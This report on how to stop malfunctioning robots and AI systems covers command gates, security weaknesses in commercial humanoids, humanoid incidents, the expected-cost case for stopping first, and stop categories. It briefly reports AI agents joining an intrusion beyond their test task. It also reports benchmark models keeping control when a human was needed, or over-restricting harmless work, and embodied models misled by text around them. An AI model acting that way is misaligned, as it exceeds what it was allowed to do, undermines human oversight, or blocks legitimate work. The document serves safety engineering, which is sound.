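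*Making actuator-boundary safety claims reproducible (SSC + conformance proposal)*, a forum post seeking funding for a prototype, proposes a small hardware device between the controller and the actuator. The device would cap speed, acceleration, effort and position regardless of the commands sent by upstream software. The post also proposes a file that states the limits, tests that include malformed commands, and records that let an outsider repeat the tests. Its author worries that unnecessary stops would tempt people to bypass the device, which is a good reason to count those stops during a trial.

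An operator could catch a movement like the warehouse swing by setting a narrower workspace for each task, since an arm that moves brackets between two trays does not need to go half a metre to the left. The safety device then needs input on which task is under way, and if the model supplies that input, the device is no longer independent of the model.

### Five checks on a command

A command needs to pass five checks before it reaches an actuator.

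| Check | What the system must establish | Usual method | A command to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who sent it | A digital certificate | A movement order from an unknown laptop |
| Authority | Whether that sender may give this order | A list of permissions | A camera program's order to move the arm |
| Integrity | Whether the message arrived unaltered | A cryptographic code attached to the message | A target angle that changed on the way |
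| Freshness | Whether the order is new and still current | A sequence number and an expiry time | A genuine order from yesterday |
| Operating mode | Whether the machine's present mode allows it | A mode switch that the system reads directly | An automatic movement during maintenance |

A fresh command is neither repeated nor late. A sequence number lets the system detect a repeated command. Delay matters because the machine may have moved: if a message takes 300 milliseconds to arrive and the gripper is moving at 1 metre per second, the gripper is 30 centimetres from where the sender last saw it. An expiry time lets the system detect late commands, but only if the clocks at both ends agree. For remote control, the system can also require a regular signal from the operator's device and treat its absence as a lost connection.

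The mode check covers commands that come from an authorised sender but are unsafe in the current conditions. For example, a scheduling program may order the arm to resume work without having received any signal that a technician has just opened the gate.

A command can pass all five checks and still be harmful. An authorised operator may press the wrong button. A learned model may also act on misleading text in its surroundings. According to *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), a report from the security company Recorded Future, researchers have demonstrated this weakness in automated driving and drone tasks. A command produced this way comes from the right program with the right permissions, so authentication cannot detect the problem. The limits on speed, force and workspace therefore have to apply to trusted senders too.

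### A single gate before the actuators

The five checks are most useful at a single gate that every command must pass last before reaching the drives. The gate rejects any command that fails a check or that no rule permits. It numbers each accepted command and records the sender, time and decision. It also records rejected commands, and a broad internal reporting list should include them.

The gate also makes residual monitoring more useful. If the monitor compares movement with the commands the gate accepted, it raises an alarm when a movement has no accepted command, even if the controller was following someone's orders. In the warehouse example, this would identify the second sender, unless that sender also got past the gate.

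Every route to the motors has to go through the gate, including handheld controllers, service ports and remote-support connections. If one route is forgotten, the gate's record will be incomplete, and an investigator may wrongly conclude that nobody sent a command. The gate should accept stop commands from more senders than it does other commands, because a delay caused by an expired certificate could injure someone. The physical emergency stop should not depend on the gate.

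### Authentication in ROS 2

Many robot developers build on ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. Despite its name, it is a collection of tools and middleware (software that passes messages between programs). ROS 2 normally sends these messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS) standard. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) lists warehouse logistics, agriculture, space exploration and automated driving among the uses of ROS 2.

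SROS 2, a set of security tools for ROS 2, adds certificates, access control and encryption, so it can check a sender's identity, a message's integrity and part of the sender's authority. For example, a developer can allow the planner, but not the camera program, to publish on the channel for arm commands. The permissions apply to channels, so they do not limit how fast a permitted sender may move the arm. The developer still has to decide how old a command may be and which operating modes allow it. SROS 2 also has to be switched on and configured, so a robot may use ROS 2 without authenticating anything.

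Authentication and encryption protect a message only once it enters the communication system. *Seeing is Not Believing* stresses that they do not establish whether the content matches the robot's physical state. A faulty encoder can send a wrong angle in a correctly signed and encrypted message, so authentication cannot replace residual monitoring or a second sensor.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites work from 2022 that found three design weaknesses in the SROS 2 security tools that could let someone keep access without authorisation. It also cites a count of more than 643 DDS services reachable from the public internet, in 34 countries. *Securing Swarms* (2025) concludes that SROS 2 alone does not guarantee security, and recommends software that looks for unusual message traffic. An operator should also test that the system refuses a sender whose permission has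 ended.

### Known weaknesses of commercial humanoids

Recorded Future's report collects weaknesses that outside researchers have found in commercial robots, mostly from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. The company sells security services, which gives it an interest in emphasising the danger, but the consequences it lists are specific:

- A person nearby could take full control of several Unitree models without touching them.
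- The intrusion could spread to other robots in the area, including ones that were not in use.
- Strangers could find an older Unitree robot dog over the internet and watch its camera, and in some cases control it.
- The G1 humanoid sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without its operator's knowledge.

If two humanoids move without a command on the same afternoon, both may have the same software fault, or the same intruder may have accessed both. The operator should compare their gate records before treating the events as separate. A robot that is switched on but idle should receive no movement commands, so even one justifies an alarm.

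Recorded Future recommends keeping robots on a separate network, monitoring the data they send out, and checking before purchase that the manufacturer has not built fixed security keys into the product. It also advises operators to track newly disclosed flaws and plan for the sudden removal of a whole fleet, including the cost of downtime. Buyers usually cannot add a command gate inside a finished humanoid, so their best opportunity to demand one is in the purchase contract.

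Researchers have studied unexplained motion and commands from unverified sources less than collisions and falls. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most concerned physical safety and fewer concerned cybersecurity.

### The Unitree H1 in May 2025

In May 2025, a video spread online of a humanoid robot thrashing while it hung from a frame. According to heise's *Malfunction*, the robot was a Unitree H1 being tested in an unidentified Chinese factory. Two engineers dodged its blows, one of them secured the frame and switched the robot off, and no one was injured.

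The cause of the incident is unknown. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* traces the most popular explanation to a YouTube channel, which suggested that the tether on the robot's head disturbed its sense of balance, so the robot reacted as if it were falling and made violent corrections. New Atlas presented this theory only as a possibility, and Unitree had not answered its inquiry when the article was published.

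Other accounts were less careful. Fox News' *Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* presents much the same explanation as the root cause, citing unnamed "engineers and robotics experts". The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* attributes the malfunction to the robot's "auto-correction system" and describes the movements as an attack on an engineer. Heise suggests that a coding error was probably responsible. None of these accounts refers to a log from the robot, so their agreement that software was at fault adds little evidence.

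A second H1 did much the same in July 2025, and people often confuse the two events. This robot belonged to REK, a robot-combat company, and was hanging from a crane. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) reports REK's Cix Liv's explanation that the team had run a full-body control policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. An operator's account of its own mistake is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess, though nobody had independently verified the video. Liv's explanation makes the balance theory of the May incident more plausible but does not confirm it.

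A command log and joint readings from May could have distinguished between the explanations. If the balance theory is right, the controller commanded the violent movements and the joints largely followed, so their position and speed residuals would have been small. A faulty drive would have produced large residuals. If the balance theory is right, a simple check outside the model could have prevented the event by blocking the balance policy from starting unless the robot's feet were carrying its weight.

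### Beijing in August 2026

Several humanoid robots failed in public in Beijing in August 2026, at the World Robot Conference and around the second World Humanoid Robot Games. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) combines some of these events in a single entry and attributes them to technical failures, but the events are more informative when examined separately.

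Videos from a conference in China show a humanoid robot lying on its back and thrashing its limbs while staff try to restrain it. The staff appear to have had difficulty switching it off. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) says that the robot's remote-control connection had "reportedly" failed. *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti*, from the Italian news agency Adnkronos, states the same failure as a fact without giving further evidence. If the connection did fail, a check for a regular signal from the remote control should have detected the failure within a fraction of a second. The failure would not explain the thrashing, since a lost connection does not by itself order a robot to move.

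Before the games, a running humanoid failed to stop, hit a padded obstacle and broke at the waist, throwing sparks. Reports disagree about the details. 快科技's *运动会名场面！一机器人高速过弯刹不住撞上配电箱* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, describes a bend and a padded electrical box. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot Snaps In Half After Full-Speed Crash* (2026) describes a cushioned wall, which the organisers had put up because earlier robots had overshot the track. Mullick (2026), in *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint*, identifies the robot as a Unitree H1. 世界新聞網's *中國機器人「翻車」短跑撞牆腰部斷裂* (2026), from a Chinese-language newspaper, describes the robot that hit the wall as unidentified and mentions a separate collision with an electrical box. The accounts may therefore combine two crashes, and it would be unwise to attribute either to a particular model.

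The 100-metre final on 26 August is the best-explained case. The winner finished in 8.64 seconds, and the robots ran into the padded wall behind the line without slowing down. According to 人民網's *人型ロボット100メートル走を専門家が解説 なぜ最後は必ず「壁に激突」するのか* (2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, hard braking at that speed would throw a robot onto its face, so the control software prioritises balance over braking. The software also starts to slow the robot only after the sensors detect the finish line. At the winner's average speed of 11.6 metres per second, a robot travels about 3.5 metres during a 0.3-second delay.

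Hitting the wall did not affect the result, and the article describes it as a tolerated way of stopping. An engineer from one team said they had chosen a compromise to get the most out of the robot. The joints may have followed their commands closely until the impact, in which case a residual monitor would not have raised an alarm before then. A limit based on stopping distance would have slowed the robots earlier. Even at a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, which may be more than a sprinting humanoid can manage without falling, the winner would have needed over 13 metres to stop.

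In Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026), Unitree's Li Delong attributes most of the falls on the obstacle course at the games to problems with balance, the order of movements and body coordination. Li works on motion control, so this opinion deserves more weight than an anonymous comment on a video. But it is a general judgement about many falls, and identifying the cause of any single fall would require that robot's records.

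## Why stopping comes before investigation

When a warehouse robot arm swings without a logged command, its operator doesn't know whether the cause is a faulty encoder, a worn brake, the AI model or an intruder. Finding out could take half an hour or several weeks. A stop-first procedure keeps the arm in a safe state during that time, because stopping a healthy machine usually does much less harm than leaving a faulty one running.

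### The argument for stopping first

Harm can grow while people look for the cause of an incident. An arm that swings into empty space may swing again when someone is standing there. OSHA's list of typical robot accidents includes an arm that moved erratically during programming and struck its operator. The chance to recover can also disappear quickly. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) restarted failed robot tasks from saved points in a simulator to see how late a rescue could still work. For one model, a scripted recovery had a reasonable chance of success at some point in 33 of 66 failures. The last such point typically came less than a third of the way through the time allowed.

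A company can restore a deleted database from a backup, but it cannot undo physical harm such as a crushed hand. It also cannot replay the same moment many times in a real warehouse, as it could in the simulator.

Early diagnoses are often wrong. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own AI agents four days later, according to Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article about interrupting dangerous technology. The first account described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective, but according to later reports, about 700 agents had joined the attack. If Hugging Face had waited for a correct explanation, the intrusion could have continued for days.

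A faulty or compromised controller also can't be relied on to report its own condition. An encoder that has slipped can still give a normal-looking position reading, and an intruder who can send commands may be able to edit the log. Passing a self-test is therefore weak evidence that the machine is safe to leave running.

Finally, stopping usually has little downside. A fixed arm with an empty gripper loses some working time and can restart later. Hyundai Robotics' manual *Safety Measures When Trial-Operating the Robot* advises that when staff expect an accident, "the most important thing is to stop the robot". Some stops are dangerous, however, so Lenovo tells operators whose robot behaves abnormally on a staircase to take manual control and steer it to level ground.

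### The expected cost of waiting

An operator can compare the two choices by multiplying the cost of each outcome by its probability. Stopping before the diagnosis pays if:

p × (1 − e^(−rT)) × H > C

Here p is the chance that the fault is real, r is the rate at which a real fault causes harm, T is the time a diagnosis takes, H is the cost of the harm and C is the cost of the stop. The term in brackets is the chance that a real fault causes harm before the diagnosis is complete. The formula assumes that the rate is constant, that the harm happens at most once and that a stop prevents it.

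Suppose, for illustration, that a real fault causes harm at a rate of 0.02 a minute, a diagnosis takes 30 minutes, the harm costs $1 million and a stop costs $500. A real fault then has a 45% chance of causing harm during the diagnosis, so the expected loss from leaving the machine running is about $451,000. Stopping is worth the $500 if the chance of a real fault is above about 0.11% ($500 divided by $451,000), or roughly 1 in 900.

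The operator therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of p. Even a 1% chance that an unexplained swing comes from a real fault is nine times the threshold. Some people will object to putting a price on an injury, but a higher price only lowers the threshold further.

Other inputs can raise it considerably:

| Change to the example | Stopping pays if the chance of a real fault exceeds |
|---|---|
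| No change | 0.11% |
| The stop has a 1% chance of causing the same $1 million harm | 2.3% |
| A diagnosis takes one minute | 2.5% |
| A real fault causes harm at 0.0002 a minute | 8.4% |
| The worst possible harm is a broken $10,000 gripper | 11% |
| The stop halts a whole production line and costs $50,000 | 11% |
| The worst harm is $10,000 and the stop costs $5,000 | Stopping never pays |

After most single changes, an unexplained swing could still easily exceed the threshold. Reversing the conclusion usually takes a combination of changes, such as a minor possible harm and an expensive stop, or a stop about as dangerous as the fault. The same swing could justify an immediate stop if the arm is beside an open workbench, but a quick look at the logs first if it is inside a locked cage.

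*Late but Valuable* (2026), a research paper on AI reasoning under deadlines, gives a worked example with a high threshold for stopping. A machine handling a plate gains 8 points if it continues and nothing is wrong, but loses 14 to 30 points if there is a fault. Quarantine, which takes the work out of use, always loses 3 points. It beats continuing only when the chance of a fault exceeds 29% for the worst fault and 50% for the mildest. The losses from a fault and from stopping are much closer in size than in the warehouse, where the harm is 2,000 times the loss from stopping. Even so, the example defaults to quarantine when the AI model answers too late.

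### When a diagnosis could change the decision

A quick check before stopping is useful only if its result could change what the operator does. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) explains that if one action is best whatever a test shows, the test has no value for that decision, and any downside to running it makes it a net loss. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) similarly finds that diagnosis has value for a software agent only if the agent thinks the true state could lie on either side of the point where its best action changes.

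Suppose the operator puts the chance of a real fault at 10% and has a log check that misses one real fault in ten and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance to 1.1%, which is still ten times the 0.11% threshold. The operator should therefore stop the arm whatever the check would show, and run the check afterwards.

Three clean results from independent checks of the same quality would lower the chance of a real fault to about 0.01%, and leaving the arm running would then be reasonable. Software that can complete all three checks in a fraction of a second could therefore sensibly run them before triggering a stop. This holds only if the checks are independent, because three programs that read the same slipped encoder can all miss the same fault.

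A stop can also make diagnosis less urgent. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (2026) describes a robot that could use an estimated 6% of its battery to identify which of several faults it has. If someone ventilates the air around it instead, the same exit route becomes acceptable under both remaining explanations, so there is no need to determine which is true. Similarly, once the warehouse arm has stopped, it is reasonably safe if the brakes hold and everyone is out of reach, whether the cause was a slipped encoder, a second sender or a senseless target from the model.

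### False alarms and lost production

At a threshold of 0.11%, an operator accepts about 900 needless stops for every real fault. At $500 each, those stops cost $450,000, about the same as the expected loss from leaving one real fault running.

The threshold does not justify stopping for every alarm from a badly tuned monitor. If the monitor raises 1,000 false alarms a day and a real fault occurs once a year, the chance that any one alarm is real is about 0.0003%. That is far below the 0.11% threshold, so under the expected-cost rule the arm should keep running. The engineers then need to fix the monitor, because its alarms give the operator almost no information.

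Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues show that when a stop saves only time, even a small share of false alarms can cancel the benefit. They tested two robot models and assumed that each task reset was equivalent to losing ten times the duration of a typical successful run. Even an ideal detector, which spots every failure at once, would lose more time than it saved if it interrupted more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. For one real monitor, which watched for a robot hand that had stopped making progress, the limit was about 1%, but it interrupted 7%. On the two main test sets, none of the real monitors did demonstrably better than never intervening.

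These results come from a simulator, and every failure was a robot running out of time. The calculation did not include injury or damage. If each failure in one of the test sets also did damage worth ten resets, the same formula would make an ideal detector worth using even if it interrupted more than half of the successful runs. Lost production is a good reason to let a slow or clumsy robot keep running, but a much weaker one when the robot might hit someone.

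A company can also plan ahead so that a stop costs less. If a spare arm can take over the work, or the next station has enough parts to continue for an hour, stopping one arm doesn't halt the line.

### Stops that people bypass, and faults that disappear

People who experience too many needless stops may cover a sensor or start ignoring the alarm, and the calculation should include the cost of this. Suppose one needless stop in 100 leads someone to disable a safeguard, and a disabled safeguard has a 10% chance of leading to the $1 million harm. Each needless stop then costs an extra $1,000, and the threshold rises from 0.11% to 0.33%. That is still low, but the bypass rate is a guess, and it could be much higher in a workplace where managers complain about every stop. Operators should count needless stops and fix the monitor that causes them before staff start bypassing safeguards.

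Hesitation is also dangerous. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts transit station and became caught in the steps. Perez reports that riders passed for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Pressing the button required neither permission nor expertise. Robot operators have more training than passengers, but a company still shouldn't expect them to calculate expected losses while standing beside a moving arm. It should do the calculation in advance and give staff a simple instruction to stop.

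A more difficult objection is that some faults vanish once the machine stops. A motor that malfunctions only when hot will cool down, a restart may clear corrupted memory, and cutting the power can destroy evidence. If stopping adds $20,000 to the cost of the investigation for these reasons, the threshold in the example rises to about 4.5%. A fault that nobody can find may also return a week later, when someone is closer to the machine and at greater risk.

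Letting the arm continue might produce better evidence, but it would expose the people nearby to the fault. Engineers can instead try to reproduce the fault by recreating the heat, load and timing with everyone out of reach, though this may fail, particularly with a learned controller. If the fault doesn't reappear, nobody has explained or repaired it, so the operator has reason to be cautious about restarting the arm.

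### California's "imminent hazard"

For self-driving cars, California DMV's regulation *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an imminent hazard as a way of operating that creates "a substantial likelihood" of causing or worsening a severe injury unless someone restricts or stops operations "before an investigation of the risk can be completed". Like the expected-cost rule, this definition depends on how long an investigation takes and what harm could happen in that time.

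The department must normally give a company 15 days' written notice before suspending or revoking its testing permit. But if it determines that the testing poses an imminent hazard, it must suspend, revoke or restrict the permit immediately, and the company can demand a hearing afterwards. According to Inside Global Tech, the department can also revoke deployment permits because of an imminent hazard.

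The department can restrict a fleet without taking every car off the road. It can reduce the number of cars, the area or the hours of operation, or require a test driver in each car. If a fault appears only in heavy rain, for example, a weather restriction could remove most of the danger with much less disruption than a full suspension. This works only if the department knows enough about the fault to choose the right limit, which it may not in the first few hours.

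"A substantial likelihood" of severe injury is a far stricter test than a 0.11% chance of a fault. The department should need stronger grounds than an operator, because it is overriding a company's decision about its whole operation, while the operator is stopping one of the company's own machines for half an hour. An operator who waited for evidence that met the legal definition of an imminent hazard would often stop the machine too late.

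### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

*The Law of Stop* also includes an unusually large study of real incidents. Perez took 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified each report by whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved conflicting classifications under rules set in advance and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental.

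In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was in progress. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Most came from companies, regulators, courts or infrastructure providers. Withdrawing a system after the harm was over did not count as a stop. When a security robot hit a small child in a shopping mall in 2016 and resumed its patrol, Perez classified the event as having no stop, even though the mall took its robots out of use within days.

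The study classified no incident as impossible to stop, but it counted a stop as possible if someone could have built the necessary technology. In 340 of the incidents without a stop, a means of stopping was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, the means was missing. Those incidents usually lacked legal authority, but for physical harms the gap was technical in 80% of cases (64 incidents). Many of these physical harms involved chatbots, for example through bad medical advice, and only 24 of the 64 technical gaps were in vehicles or robots.

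The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Kappa can look low when most cases fall into one category, as they did for the first question. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five.

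The finding that most harmful systems kept running is therefore more reliable than the findings about what could have stopped them. It still doesn't show how often stops succeed, because a robot stopped before it hurts anyone may never appear in the database. The study also did not measure how much harm an earlier stop would have prevented. Its most useful result for a robot operator is the shortage of technical means to stop the system in physical incidents, since a stop-first rule is of little use without them.

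### Whether a model can make the decision

A robot's own AI model could in theory decide when to continue, when to fix a problem and when to call for help. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models make this choice. Of its 1,632 tasks, 1,092 show a single image and 540 show a sequence of images from a robot's work. In the sequences, a model can proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, add safety constraints, recover by itself or call a human. It passes a task only if it chooses the right response, identifies the risk where there is one and proposes a workable next step.

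Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall, with 61.5% on sequences and 56.1% on single images. The choice between recovering and calling a human produced errors in both directions:

| Model | Called a human when it could have recovered | Recovered or continued when it needed a human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before safety training | 7% | 53% |
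| Qwen3.5-4B, after safety training | 56% | 0% |

Under the stop-first argument, an unnecessary call for help is usually less harmful than a missed one. Most of Claude's errors were unnecessary calls, but it still kept control in about one in eleven cases that needed a person. There appear to have been only 53 such cases, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. Safety training stopped the small Qwen model from keeping control when a person was needed, but made it far too cautious. The trained model restricted 72% of the harmless sequences, which would give people in a workplace a strong reason to bypass it.

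A model can choose the right response without understanding what went wrong. In cases where the models correctly chose to recover, Claude misidentified the cause of the failure 11% of the time and InternVL3.5-8B 62.5% of the time. A model may also judge an incident less well if it joins halfway through. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on sequences fell from 57.4% to 43.1% when it saw only the latest image.

The benchmark used AI-generated video instead of real robots, and another AI model graded the explanations and proposed actions. When experts relabelled a sample of the sequences, their majority vote matched the official answer 92% of the time, so some of the models' apparent errors may be matters of judgement. The results still support letting a model request a stop, but they are a poor reason to let it veto one. The robot should stop when the person beside it presses the button, even if the model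 recommends continuing.

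## How to stop a machine, including one that is dangerous to switch off

A stop should bring a machine to a safe state. For a fixed arm, that usually means standing still with the power off. A walking humanoid, a car in traffic or a drone in flight needs power, and sometimes further movement, to reach a safe state. The operator therefore has to work out in advance which kind of stop suits each machine and what that stop depends on.

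### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

EN 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop removes it immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled stop, but leaves the power on.

| Machine | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
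|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | The brakes clamp the joints, and the gripper may leave its planned path | The arm slows along its path, then the brakes hold it | The motors hold the arm still |
| Wheeled mobile robot | The brakes lock the wheels, and a loose load may slide off | The robot slows gently, then the brakes hold it | The robot stands still and can drive off again |
| Walking humanoid | The robot falls | The robot sits or kneels, then switches off | The robot stands and keeps balancing |

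Category 0 depends on the fewest working parts, so it is the natural choice when nobody trusts the controller. But an abrupt stop can also cause harm. If the friction coefficient between a box and the robot carrying it is 0.3, the box starts to slide when the robot brakes at more than about 2.9 metres per second squared. At that rate, a robot travelling at 2 metres per second needs about 70 centimetres to stop. Harder braking shortens the distance but may throw the box off.

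A Category 1 stop is gentler, but it needs a controller to slow the arm. If the warehouse arm's ordinary controller does this, and that controller also caused the unexplained swing, the arm may not slow down at all. An independent safety device should therefore cut the power after a fixed time, whatever the arm is doing. If that time is half a second, an arm moving at 1 metre per second could travel 50 centimetres before the device cuts the power.

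Category 2 allows the quickest recovery, but a fault or an unknown sender can set the machine moving again. ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, allows only categories 0 and 1, which is awkward for a humanoid that needs power to stay upright.

### Emergency, protective and software stops

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button. A safety device, such as a light curtain, triggers a protective stop automatically. A software stop is a command, such as "pause" or "end the task", that passes through the robot's usual programs.

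Microsoft's internal robot safety rules require every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. Each must halt all robot motion and any other hazardous function in the robot's cell. The protective stop works even when nobody has noticed the problem. The emergency stop is slower, because a person has to notice the danger and reach the button, but it covers problems that no sensor is set up to detect.

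An operator can send a software stop from a distance, and a legged robot can keep its balance while carrying it out. However, the stop relies on the computer that may have caused the problem.

The documentation for Beam Bots, a software framework for building robots, warns that the framework runs on a virtual machine that doesn't guarantee response times. Routine memory clean-up can pause any process, and a heavy load can delay a stop by anything from milliseconds to seconds. If the virtual machine crashes, none of the shutdown routines run. The documentation therefore ranks a physical emergency stop, which interrupts the power directly, above every other safeguard. A hardware watchdog, which is a separate circuit that cuts the power if the software stops sending a regular signal, ranks second.

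A watchdog detects that a program has crashed or frozen when the program's regular signal stops. It doesn't detect dangerous commands from a program that is still running and sending the signal. At least one stop therefore has to work without the AI model or the computer it runs on, and a person has to be able to trigger it. Some robot computers now include separate safety hardware. For example, NVIDIA sells one with a safety processor that has its own power, inputs and outputs.

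Software can also fail halfway through a stop. Beam Bots calls switching off the actuators "disarming". Each piece of hardware has one program that manages it and supplies a routine to make it safe. When someone disarms the robot, all the routines run at once, and each has five seconds to finish. If they all succeed, the robot is disarmed. If any fails or runs out of time, the robot enters an error state, which means the hardware may not be safe. Nobody can then re-arm the robot until an operator acknowledges the failure.

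Without that third state, the software would have to report the robot as either armed or disarmed, and either report could mislead someone about to approach it. The operator should still check the motors before acknowledging the failure, because the acknowledgement only records that a person has accepted the situation. A motor that no program owns could stay live while the robot reports a successful disarm. Five seconds is also long enough for a moving arm to injure someone standing beside it.

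Wireless emergency stops can also fail when radio interference blocks the command. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a talk from Amazon Robotics, describes a scenario in which this happens and the robot cannot detect that a command was sent. Negri proposes that the robot acknowledge each safety command within 10 milliseconds. If it doesn't, the sender repeats the command up to three times, with the aim that it always arrives within 50 milliseconds. At the robot's top speed of 2 metres per second, a 50-millisecond delay adds 10 centimetres to the stopping distance. These are design targets for a system still in development, and Negri reports no field results.

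### The stopping procedure

The person who sees the movement triggers the stop, preferably from outside the machine's reach. If the machine has not visibly started to stop within about a second, that person should use the next available method without first finding out why the first one failed. The last method to try is cutting the power.

Someone then has to look at the machine itself to confirm that it has stopped moving and that no stored energy can restart it, because a status screen shows only what the software has recorded. Energy can remain in a raised arm, a compressed spring, a pressurised air line or the capacitors of a motor drive, which may hold a dangerous charge for several minutes after the power is disconnected. Staff should support a raised part before they release the pressure that holds it up.

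A fallen robot needs the same caution. Under the incident procedure attributed to Skild, staff press the emergency stop immediately after a fall and do not set the robot upright while it has power. They also check for loose cables before switching it on again, because a fall can disconnect an internal cable without visible damage.

Everyone else stays away until these checks are complete. Microsoft tells staff to stay outside a machine's risk zone until the machine is in emergency-stop mode or has no power. For an arm with an unexplained fault, that zone should cover its full reach, because the arm has already left the path its task required. Before anyone enters a cell to clear a jam or do maintenance, Microsoft also requires lockout/tagout, in which workers lock the power source off and attach a tag. If a person could be completely inside the barrier, it must open easily from the inside,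 even without power.

The next step is to prevent a restart. Grainger College of Engineering's *Robotics Safety* recommends a lockable disconnect switch and a design that keeps the robot from restarting automatically after a power cut. Scheduled jobs and remote connections need blocking too. In one of Negri's scenarios, a mobile robot stops for a person, the AI's confidence in its perception recovers, and the robot moves off while the person is only 80 centimetres away.

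A command sent before a stop can also arrive after someone has re-armed the robot. Beam Bots therefore gives each arming session a new identifier and attaches it to every command when the command is sent. The actuator rejects any command that carries an earlier session's identifier.

Finally, someone decides whether sister machines must stop as well. The answer depends on what they share with the first machine.

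| Suspected cause | Machines to consider stopping |
|---|---|
| A worn brake or slipped encoder | This machine, and any others of the same batch that fail an inspection |
| The model or a software update | Every machine with the same version, starting with those near people |
| An unknown sender | Every machine that the sender could reach |
| No idea yet | Machines with the same software or on the same network, until a check narrows the cause |

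If the suspected cause is an unknown sender, staff should avoid relying on the compromised network to stop the fleet. They should also consider where the machines will stop. Under Microsoft's rules, a mobile robot must not stop where it blocks an emergency exit, fire alarm or fire extinguisher. If 40 warehouse robots all freeze in the aisles, some may block one of these. Where the suspected fault allows it, it is safer to send the robots to parking places in small groups.

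A fleet that stops to ask for help can also overwhelm the people who provide it. Waymo's robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. But some cars asked remote staff to confirm that they could proceed, and the spike in requests left cars stuck at intersections, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo suspended its service until the next day.

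The company had more than 2,500 vehicles around that time and about 70 remote assistants on duty at once, or about 36 vehicles per assistant. If every vehicle sent one question at the same time and each answer took 30 seconds, the last vehicle would wait about 18 minutes. An operator planning a fleet-wide stop should do this calculation first.

### Held loads, trapped people and drones

When the power fails, a spring can keep a gripper shut, but a vacuum cup drops its load once the vacuum leaks away. An arm may therefore have to put its load down before the power goes off. MYBOTSHOP's *GO2 User Manual*, for a robot dog that can carry an arm, tells users to return the arm to its home position before powering it down.

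Lowering the load first makes sense for a planned shutdown. After an unexplained swing, it is usually safer to hold the arm still and keep people out from under it, provided that the brakes and the gripper can hold without the controller. Lowering the load would rely on the same controller for another movement.

A stop can also keep a person trapped, because the brakes hold the machine in place. Burro's *Emergency Procedure* covers a related case, in which one of the company's mobile robots is stuck against a wall with its bumper or stop button pressed in, so the brakes stay on. An operator can hold the button through a countdown and then has 30 seconds to drive the robot away. Grainger College of Engineering recommends having a way to move the joints by hand without power where possible. This is better for freeing a trapped person because it doesn't involve the controller. Staff need to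 practise it, because they won't have time to read the manual in an emergency.

Cutting the power is often the most dangerous way to stop a drone. Ignoring air resistance, a drone whose motors stop at 50 metres hits the ground about 3 seconds later at 31 metres per second. The drone can instead descend on the spot if it can stay level and control its thrust. Hovering in one place also requires a reliable position estimate, and flying home requires that estimate, a clear route and enough battery.

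If the operator suspects that a drone's position estimate is wrong, descending on the spot is usually better than flying home, as long as nobody is below. A parachute with its own trigger lets the operator stop the drone without relying on the flight computer.

### The humanoid feasibility study

Stopping and staying upright conflict most clearly in a walking humanoid. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this conflict the "fail-passive gap". Conventional safety standards assume a fail-passive machine, one that becomes safe when it loses power, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which lasts only as long as its sensors, software and motors keep working.

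The researchers, who work at Siemens, built a test cell to find out where the standard methods fail. A Unitree G1 humanoid carried a small cube between two points along a conveyor, in a partly enclosed area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain monitored the open side. The light curtain and an emergency-stop button were wired to a safety controller, an industrial computer built and certified for safety functions. The controller sent stop commands to the robot by radio.

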